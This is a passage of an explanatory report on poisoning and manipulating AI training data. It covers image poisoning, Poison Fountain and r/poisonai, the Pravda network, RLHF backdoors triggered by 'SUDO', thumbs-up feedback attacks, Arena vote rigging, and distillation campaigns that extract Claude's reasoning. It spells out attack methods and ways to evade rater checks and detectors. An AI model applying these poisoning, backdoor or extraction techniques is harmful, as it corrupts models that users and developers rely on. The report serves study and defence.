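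Shan and colleagues needed fewer than 100 such pictures to control what Stable Diffusion SDXL drew for a chosen word. Fifty were usually enough to make it draw cows when asked for cars. The damage spread to related subjects, so poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon". After about 250 attacks on different words, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures. But the researchers trained an existing version of SDXL further on new pictures instead of starting from scratch. The poisoned pictures therefore had to outweigh only the clean pictures in that update, which is easier than outweighing everything the model had ever seen.

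A later paper, *LightShed*, describes a program that removes these alterations. Because tools like Nightshade are publicly available, anyone can run them on clean pictures to produce plenty of examples for training a network to recognise and subtract their changes. LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection, according to the University of Cambridge, where the paper's first author works. Zhang and colleagues cite other studies in which simple processing, such as enlarging a picture, weakened this kind of protection.

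The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* reports that by the time LightShed appeared, people had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style from models, almost nine million times. Tools for altering images were also the most discussed form of resistance in the Reddit posts that Zhang and colleagues studied, with 953 mentions, compared with 70 for other poisoning tools and 39 for tarpits.

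Nightshade no longer reliably makes a picture useless for training. Artists can't recall copies that are already online, so those copies keep their old protection while removal tools improve. Nightshade may still deter developers from ignoring artists' refusals, as Shan and colleagues proposed, because developers who ignore them have to find and clean the altered pictures. It will deter them less as cleaning gets easier.

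### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, supplies false pages to site owners who want to mislead text models. Its website declares an intention to damage machine intelligence, which it calls a threat to the human species, as quoted in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). An anonymous insider told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

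To use Poison Fountain, a site owner changes a few lines in the server's settings. When a known crawler requests a page, the server fetches a text from Poison Fountain's feed and sends it to the crawler. The feed generates a new text for each request, so a collector who finds one can't find the others by searching for copies of it. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect on every participating site without any work by the owners.

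Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these texts, and three people checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one false fact, misused programming function or piece of broken logic in 68% of the sample. One text was a fluent report on a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. The remaining 32% of the sample had none of these errors, so the feed also supplies some usable material.

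They then ran the texts, along with output from the two tarpits and some real pages, through three public filtering processes for web text.

| Material | Passes FineWeb | Passes C4 | Passes DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes text, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine text | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
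| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's filters rejected most of the failing Poison Fountain texts because they looked like technical documentation, in which many "words" are numbers or symbols, and not because they contained errors. The filters rejected real documentation even more often. Code passed more easily. The filters behind StarCoder2, a family of programming models, accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. But StarCoder2's developers collect code from repositories rather than web pages, so someone would first have to upload the false code to a repository.

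Very little of this material has turned up in public data. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's address. Each monthly crawl contains roughly two billion pages, so that is about one page in 860 million. Commercial crawlers may have taken more, but their operators don't publish what they store.

The one tarpit page known to be in FineWeb came from the Nepenthes maze. It contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", yet FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. FineWeb's filters were measured to keep 3% of the maze's pages, and the crawl held 34 of them, so about one would be expected to get through.

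Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on this material, so its effect on a model is unknown. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* traces the project's inspiration to research in which a small amount of poisoned data was enough to affect a model. But the 250 documents in the best-known experiment were all designed to train the model to give the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors differ from one document to the next, which is closer to general sabotage, where the share of bad data matters, so its supporters would need far more sites to take part.

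### Corrupting training or misleading a search

A second campaign began in the same month on Reddit, where members of the community r/poisonai post absurd news for AI systems to pick up. The community had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). One headline quoted in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* was that vanilla soy lattes are legally three bean soup.

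The community's best-known success came in June 2026. Members wrote that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after JD Vance bit him. By 25 June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers to search queries, was showing users the false claim that Trump was dead. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer.

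AdNews described this as a language model absorbing the story, and OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes it to "poisoned training or input data". The evidence points to input data, which here means the pages that a chatbot with live search finds, adds to the user's question and uses to write its answer, without any change to the model. The rabies story was less than three weeks old, the answer cited the page it relied on, and the company corrected the error quickly. A falsehood learned in training would normally take months to appear and would be harder to remove.

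| | Corrupting training | Misleading a live search |
|---|---|---|
| Time until an effect appears | Usually months | Hours or days |
| What has to happen | A crawler copies the page, filters keep it and the model learns from it | The search finds the page and the chatbot believes it |
| How long the page must stay online | Until the crawler copies it | Usually until someone asks about it |
| What the developer can do | Retrain without the page, or train further on clean data | Drop the page or site from the search |

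It is easy to confuse false pages that a model learned in training with those it found through search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a false page ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app was repeating the ranking. That is far too fast for training, despite the post's title. A tester can check more directly by asking the same model the same question with search turned off.

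Companies use the same weakness for profit. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) reports that marketing firms have flooded a Reddit community about health experiments with promotional and fake posts to influence ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that whether this counts as poisoning or a brand campaign depends on perspective. Reddit has rules against misleading AI-generated content but told AdNews it has left r/poisonai alone because the community is clearly satire.

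### The Pravda network

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network may be trying to do both. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and friendly commentators. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that leading chatbots repeated its claims in 33% of their answers to NewsGuard's questions (Meduza, 2025).

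The American Sunlight Project, a research group, thinks the network is aimed at AI models more than at human readers and calls this "LLM grooming". The group writes of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, while DFRLab considers the intent almost certain. DFRLab points out that the network's English-language site gives crawlers a full list of its pages, but ordinary publishers also do this to help search engines.

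DFRLab's audit shows that the pages reach a major source of training data. Common Crawl held 37 of the English-language site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 would make up about one page in 600,000 across twelve monthly crawls of two billion pages each. That is roughly a sixth of the smallest share that shifted a small model's preference between two companies in Graf and colleagues' study.

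The audit couldn't show whether any model had learned from these pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. When DFRLab gave it the first sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from that site, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a given model.

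Some later accounts do not make this distinction. Breaking Defense's opinion piece *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* describes Pravda content as "baked directly into training data" and adds that a major model reproduced "this content". The text the model reproduced came from RT and press releases, not the Pravda network.

A rival explanation is that chatbots cite Pravda sites when they find nothing better. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, researchers put 13 questions about Kremlin claims to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating them from two cities, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Of the 34 answers with such links, four used them to support a falsehood. Nearly all 34 responded to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press hadn't covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids.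 They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

The low figures are good evidence that ordinary users rarely saw Pravda's claims in these chatbots, but weaker evidence about the network's aims. A data void explains why a chatbot picks a Pravda page, but not why someone wrote it. A propagandist who knows which subjects have little coverage can write about those subjects, and the researchers accept that people can create voids deliberately.

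The experiment also provides little evidence about training, because the chatbots it tested could search the web. Gaps in the available text could matter in training too, for the same reason Nightshade works with so few pictures. If a subject has hardly any other text, a few hundred articles could outweigh everything else about it in a model's training data, even if they are a tiny share of the archive.

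### Self-defence, protest or sabotage

People who justify false pages as self-defence argue first that the alternatives are weak. Shan and colleagues argue that a developer can easily ignore an opt-out list or a line in robots.txt, and that outsiders can't check whether it has. Thomson compares poisoning to the make-up patterns that artists designed against facial recognition, and sees it as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users.

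This argument is strongest where refusal doesn't work. An owner whose host reliably blocks training crawlers has little need to deceive them, but blocking crawlers by name would have let through a quarter of the traffic on Silvers' site, and an artist on someone else's platform may be unable to block them at all. AI Labyrinth fits the argument well, because crawlers that follow instructions never enter it. Poison Fountain fits less well if an owner sends false pages to crawlers that would have obeyed a request to stay away, and the rabies story doesn't fit, because it protected nobody's work.

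An article in Stuff (2026) defends poisoning as protest in the tradition of civil disobedience and of workers who put salt in hotel sugar bowls or broke farm machinery. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, replies that such tricks easily show the limits of AI systems but are hard to count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content. The comparison with civil disobedience fits r/poisonai, whose members post their jokes in public, better than it fits Poison Fountain, whose texts work only if collectors fail to notice them.

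The main objection is that false pages can harm people outside the dispute. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* calls this a huge risk of collateral damage. Someone who asks a search engine whether the president is dead may get a false answer, and a programmer may get faulty code from a chatbot, though neither has copied anyone's work. Defenders can reply that a company that takes pages without permission and sells the results is responsible for checking them. That reply is more convincing when the false page contains an absurd story about rabies than when it contains a subtle bug, which a careful developer could also miss.

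Poisoned data meant for the largest companies could also do more damage to their smaller competitors, because DFRLab expects smaller companies and open projects to rely more on public archives and to filter them less thoroughly. Cloudflare avoids part of this problem by filling its maze with real scientific facts that have nothing to do with the site. These pages waste crawlers' time without adding false information to the training data. This approach doesn't meet the aims of Poison Fountain's members, who want the models themselves to fail.

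## Manipulating labels, ratings and user feedback

People who rate a chatbot's answers have a more direct route into its training than people who post false web pages, because the developer asks for their ratings and has built a system to learn from them. A false page only reaches the model if a crawler collects it and it gets through the filters.

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Within a day Tay was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. According to PCWorld, many people suspected a "repeat after me" function, which would have made Tay repeat a phrase and also add it to its vocabulary. If Tay did add the phrases to its vocabulary, the users were poisoning its training data rather than just misleading a finished program.

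Developers collect people's judgements by paying annotators to compare answers and by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. On public websites, visitors choose which of two models answered better. Many developers also keep ordinary conversations for training, because a user's thanks or complaint can show whether an answer was good.

Paid annotators get written instructions, so they know what the developer wants and roughly what it will do with their answers. Chatbot users can see the feedback button but usually can't tell whether or when anyone will train on their votes.

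### How comparisons train a chatbot

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts such choices. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

−log s(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher and large when it scores lower. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

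Suppose a set of 100,000 comparisons contains only 50 honest ones on some narrow topic, with 40 favouring answer A and 10 favouring answer B. If the reward model can fit this topic freely, the loss is lowest when s(r(A) − r(B)) equals 80%, the share favouring A. A then scores ln(40/10) = 1.39 higher than B. If an adversary adds 40 comparisons favouring B, B leads 50 to 40 and r(A) − r(B) becomes ln(40/50) = −0.22. The reward model now scores B higher, although the added comparisons are only 0.04% of the set.

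The last stage of training can turn a narrow lead into a strong preference. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in their scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot used to give both answers equally often, the odds of it giving B rather than A are now (50/40)¹⁰, or about 9 to 1. Without the attack, it would have given A almost every time.

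A real reward model doesn't learn each topic separately, so honest comparisons on related topics may pull its scores back towards A, or the false ones may distort its scores on those topics too. The attack also depends on finding a topic that few people have rated. If there had been 5,000 honest comparisons with the same split, the adversary would have needed more than 3,000 false ones to put B ahead.

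An adversary who can change existing labels needs about half as many as one who can only add new ones, because each change takes a vote from A and gives it to B. In the example, 16 changed labels would put B ahead, compared with 31 added ones. But changing other people's labels requires access to the stored data or to their accounts.

### A malicious annotator

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested what a dishonest annotator could do. They used a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. In some comparisons, they added "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and swapped the labels so that the harmful answer was marked as preferred. They wanted a chatbot that would obey any harmful request containing that word and behave normally otherwise.

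The reward model was easy to corrupt. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on clean data scored the harmless answer higher in about 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. When 212 poisoned comparisons made up 0.5% of the training data, that share fell to 42.5% for pairs with the trigger but was still about 74% for pairs without it.

Corrupting the chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data. The backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100, were poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if the researchers trained for twice as long or poisoned only prompts about murder. Rando and Tramèr had expected this stage to be harder for the attacker, since an annotator can't choose or label what the chatbot writes during it. But when the attack succeeded, it also worked on harmful subjects that the poisoned examples hadn't covered.

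The experiment gave the annotator a lot of access. He wrote the prompts and judged the answers, the developer used the same prompts in both stages, and nobody checked his labels. Rando and Tramèr modelled this on a process Anthropic published in 2022, but they accept that poisoning 5% of the data may be impractical. They also used a fixed-size dataset, so their results can't show whether the attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of comparisons.

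### An ordinary user with a thumbs-up button

A chatbot user has less control than an annotator, because she can vote only on what the chatbot writes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) describes how she can get around this limit by telling the chatbot to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails. She then votes for the false statement and against the true one. The false statement has to come up often enough to collect votes, but not every time, because training can do little to strengthen an answer the model already always gives. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of trials.

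For the main tests, the researchers used 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 from a simulated attacker and the rest from a public dataset. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, using KTO, which learns from single upvotes and downvotes without a separate reward model. Then they asked the model questions that didn't mention a coin.

| What the attacker promoted | Model picks it in a two-option question | Model produces it in an open question |
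|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, the "wag" | 65%, up from 5% | No effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No effect |
| Code with a security check switched off | 53% | 60% |

The model had learned to pick the false statements from a list but seldom produced them in open answers. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were false, only 16% of those answers contained the planted material. Insecure code did carry over to open answers, probably because the model could already write it and the votes only had to make it more common. Faulty code is therefore the more serious risk, since programmers ask for a script instead of choosing between two options.

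The effect also depends on the training method. With DPO, a common alternative that learns from pairs of answers, the figures were only 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but that seems to overstate the similarity.

As in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the number of false examples mattered more than their share. With 100 false votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false news 73% of the time. A large chatbot service could have far more feedback than that, and nobody has tested the attack at such a scale. The attack also assumes that the developer trains on votes without looking at them. A developer who did look would easily find 200 requests from one account to flip a coin about the same animal.

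### Changed labels and automatic rewards

Research from 2026 leaves it unclear how much false feedback an attacker needs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a large number of them. This doesn't contradict the example of answers A and B, since steering a whole model is harder than changing its behaviour on one neglected topic. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that researchers have developed defences against random labelling errors when training on a stored dataset, but few against an attacker who chooses labels to produce a particular behaviour.

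Developers can sometimes avoid manipulated ratings by not asking people for ratings. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right and reward the model accordingly. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this kind of training as essentially robust to poisoned preferences, because it uses no outside ratings. An attacker can still corrupt the training if strangers' computers generate the answers used for it, as in some decentralised projects. Developers also still need people's opinions for much of what a chatbot does, because no program can check qualities such as the tact of a condolence letter.

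### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known site for comparing models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site names the models only after the vote. The votes determine a ranking that AI companies use in their marketing.

Votes on LMArena can also be used as training data. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that Singh, Nan and colleagues found that companies can collect the prompts and preferences from comparisons involving their models. Training on this data raised a model's rank, even though the model did slightly worse on other tests. A false vote can therefore distort both the ranking and the models that companies tune to rank higher.

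Arena calculates its ratings with the same mathematics as a reward model. It treats the probability that one model beats another as the logistic function of the difference between their ratings, and finds the ratings that best fit all the votes.

Arena hides models' names to stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that this protection is weak. Asking a model for its name usually works, but Arena discards votes when an answer reveals it. The researchers instead collected 50 answers per model to each of many prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier recognised most of the 22 models more than 95% of the time.

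They then simulated an attacker on a copy of Arena's records, which contained about 1.7 million votes. The attacker voted only when the classifier found the target model, so most prompts produced no vote.

| Change in rank | Votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient way to raise a target model's ranking than voting only on that model. The site calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models also changes the target's rating. If the target has often beaten model X, votes that raise X's rating also raise the target's, because its past wins now count as wins over a stronger model. An attacker who can identify every model can therefore use every comparison.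 In an idealised simulation with 20,000 new votes, this method raised target models by about 10 places, compared with about 4 when the attacker voted only on the target. Target models rose 5 or 6 places even when they never appeared in the new comparisons.

The most effective version of the attack used Arena's published voting records to calculate the effect of each vote. Another version needed only the public ratings. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker sometimes misidentified them, the first version raised the target model by an average of 5 places and the second by 3.

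Which model ranks first can depend on very few votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the leader. In both votes, the leading model had lost to one ranked below 40th. The researchers picked these votes with hindsight, which a voter can't do, so the result shows how close the top two models were but doesn't measure how hard an attack would be. MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 ratings.

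Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that if 10% of votes were poor, models could move up or down the rankings by as many as 5 places, whether the voters were hostile or just didn't care.

### Evidence of real attacks

All of these experiments used simulated leaderboards or private copies of datasets. In January 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. An anonymous Reddit user has since claimed to have rigged votes with a script and made more than $10,000 by betting on the result, but this is unconfirmed. Arena replied that it had protections and that attackers may not notice when the site filters out their votes.

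Bettors could plausibly have a motive to manipulate Arena's ranking, because prediction markets take bets on which model will lead it on a given date. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post by the security company Castle, suggests that attackers could keep accounts dormant until shortly before a bet is settled and reuse them for several bets. An operator who watches only for steady, long-term manipulation could miss these short bursts of activity.

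Companies can also improve their rank without false votes. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested at least 27 private versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. In their experiments, submitting ten nearly identical versions and keeping the best could add about 100 points to a rating, mostly through luck. Arena replied that any company may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that its policy has been public since March 2024.

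There is no public account of anyone successfully poisoning a commercial chatbot's preference data. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a developer who discovered such an attack would have little reason to disclose it, and a backdoor like Rando and Tramèr's would leave ordinary test scores unchanged.

### Checking the raters

Employers of annotators have several ways to catch bad work, but most catch carelessness better than dishonesty. One is to show an annotator the same comparison twice, some time apart. This often exposes a bored annotator who clicks at random and contradicts himself, but it misses an adversary who gives the same answer both times because he follows a rule, such as always preferring the answer that praises a certain company.

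Employers also check annotators by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. Suppose an annotator does 1,000 comparisons, 50 of them with known answers, and lies in 40 of the 1,000. If the known-answer questions are spread at random, he can expect to lie on two of them and score 96%, enough to pass almost any test. If he can recognise them, he will get them all right. One clue is that they are often easier than the rest, because the employer needs answers that nobody disputes. Annotators who compare notes can also look for questions that several of them have received.

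Employers can also measure how often annotators agree with one another, but honest people often disagree. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's own paper, compared visitors' votes with the judgements of graduate students who checked the answers carefully. The two groups agreed in 72% to 83% of cases, and some of the disputed answers were equally defensible. If an honest annotator disagrees with a colleague 22% of the time, an annotator who deliberately reverses 4% of his judgements will disagree about 24% of the time. Distinguishing that difference from chance would take roughly 1,400 comparisons judged by both the annotator and the colleague. Employers who set a stricter limit on disagreement would mostly remove honest people with unusual tastes.

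Asking three people and taking the majority helps against a lone liar but less against a group. If a share c of annotators collude, the chance that at least two of the three belong to the group is

3c²(1 − c) + c³.

With c = 10%, this is only 2.8%. But on a topic that needs rare skills, such as an uncommon language, the colluders might make up half of the available annotators and would then control half of the results. Their perfect agreement with each other would also make their work look reliable.

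On Arena, visitors write their own prompts, so the operator can't easily insert known-answer questions. It can instead compare each visitor's votes with those of ordinary users. One test multiplies the probabilities of all the visitor's votes to get a likelihood L, and flags the visitor if −2 ln L is unusually high. In simulations, this caught attackers who voted randomly whenever the target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those cases. Min and colleagues found that making about a fifth of the votes in their best attack normal could reduce detection to 20%, and that this reduced the attack's gain in rank by less than 15%.

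The operator can respond by publishing a slightly wrong ranking. An attacker who copies the ranking to look normal also copies its errors, which makes him easier to detect. But honest readers get the wrong ranking too, and the errors have to be fairly large to be useful.

Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for a model that was a clear underdog based on past results. This filter works even if an attacker spreads the votes over many accounts, but at its strictest setting, Min and colleagues' attacks still moved a model up 6 or 7 places. It also discards honest votes for underdogs.

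Limits per account mainly make an attack more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating* gives the cost as

⌈N/m⌉ × (price of an account) + N × (cost per action) + (cost of the classifier),

where N is the number of actions and m the number that each account may take. The brackets mean rounding up. The researchers put the classifier at $440. Moving a model from 5th to 1st took 206,000 prompts, so with an invented limit of 100 prompts per account and a price of $1 each, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts and pay about $2,500 in total. That is less than the Reddit user claimed to have won.

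If the site refused to count repeated prompts, the attacker's cost could rise much further, because each prompt would need new training data at about $2.20. That is about $6,900 for 3,127 votes. If the site also treated prompts that led to no vote as used, the cost for all 206,000 prompts would be about $450,000. However, Min and colleagues trained a classifier that worked well enough on prompts it had never seen, which would let an attacker avoid most of this expense. A company promoting its own model would have an even easier task, since it can save every answer the model gives and look for a match.

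A rich attacker can also hire people to vote from their own accounts. These voters would pass any test for bots, and if they voted honestly on every pair that didn't include the target, their records would look much like those of other visitors.

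## Altering model outputs to spoil their use as training data

Developers can collect training data by inviting people to vote on and rate a chatbot's answers, or by sending a competitor's chatbot many questions and saving its answers. If the competitor notices, it may want those answers to be useless for training. The competitor is then the adversary, and the company saving the answers is the collector.

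A chatbot's provider has better means of interfering than a website owner who sends false pages to a crawler. The provider sees each customer's account, payment method and questions, and it generates each answer on request, so it can alter one customer's answers without changing anyone else's.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, which lowers that text's perplexity (its unpredictability to the student).

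When one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher), the most useful text is the reasoning trace, the working that the teacher writes out before its final answer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that tens of thousands of traces can be enough to give a student reasoning skills comparable to the teacher's.

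Distillation is a standard technique that AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers it to customers as a service. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from its model Claude in over 16 million exchanges.

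| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the harvesting with requests from unrelated customers, which made it harder to find.

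The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, so the volume from a single account would not always look suspicious. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts instead. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. Variations of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which seems harmless on its own, arrived tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same skill. Anthropic also used the requests' metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek, and found that it matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

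Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider can therefore use its own release schedule to guess when some collectors will be most active.

Anthropic's evidence comes mostly from its own records, and the company has an interest in the conclusion. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's AI progress. Anthropic argues that distillation explains much of that progress and so strengthens the case for the restrictions. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies gained. DeepSeek had 150,000, far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million but more than enough for a useful set of reasoning traces.

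OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) write that those early allegations were later rebutted, citing a *Nature* paper by DeepSeek's own researchers, and that Anthropic and Google then raised them again.

### Later campaigns

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The report names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's account. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves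 out the cost of harvested data.

Some of the advisory's dates conflict. It says DeepSeek harvested outputs from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the harvesting dates would still be wrong.

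Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. Alibaba's was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times the total of the three earlier campaigns. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

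Collectors have also found ways to get Claude's answers without writing the questions themselves. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using Claude to answer some of its own users and keeping the exchanges for training. Real people ask these questions about ordinary problems, so the questions lack the repetition that exposed the earlier campaigns.

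### Blocking and hiding

Banning accounts is the simplest countermeasure, but like blocking a crawler, it alerts the collector. The three agencies therefore recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected harvesters receive. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), providers can vary how answers arrive at correct information, make the style inconsistent, limit the depth of the reasoning, or switch the customer to a weaker model without notice. These changes can all leave the facts in an answer correct.

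NSA, CISA and FBI report that collectors run quality checks on the outputs they harvest to detect countermeasures. Altered answers therefore have to spoil training while still passing those checks.

Providers also withhold the most valuable text. Claude, GPT and Gemini models show customers a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the full trace. Harvesters respond by asking for the reasoning in another form. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request. DeepSeek showed Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the thinking behind that answer. Another collector asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages.

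One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Claude's defences rejected most of them, but the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Visible refusals make this search easy because the collector learns at once which techniques fail. If the provider had instead returned plausible but altered reasoning, the lab would have had to train on it or check it closely to learn that a technique had failed.

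### Fake tools in Claude Code

The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked in March 2026 and contained a feature for planting fake tool definitions. A tool definition gives a model a tool's name, purpose and required inputs so that the model can use it, for example to open a file or run a test. Anyone who recorded the traffic to train another model would save the fake definitions along with the real ones, and that model might then try to use tools that don't exist.

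The code shows that someone at Anthropic built this feature, but it can't show how often the feature ran, which customers it affected, or whether a competitor ever trained on the result. The feature may not do much harm. A model is unlikely to call a tool that does nothing, so a collector could delete every tool definition that never leads to a call and lose only a few rarely used real tools. Collectors have also known to look for fake tools since the code leaked.

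### Antidistillation sampling

Fake tools affect only the recordings of one product. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that alters the model's reasoning by steering the teacher model towards words that would make a student model trained on its output worse.

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one at random according to those probabilities. Before each pick, the method estimates how much each token would harm a student model trained on it. The provider doesn't know what model the collector will train, so it uses a small model of its own, with parameters θ, as a stand-in. It also chooses a task to protect, such as solving maths problems, and measures the stand-in's error on that task as a loss ℓ(θ).

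Suppose the stand-in took one small training step, of size η, on a token v that follows the text x. The harm is the resulting change in its loss:

Δ(v) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(v | x; θ)) − ℓ(θ).

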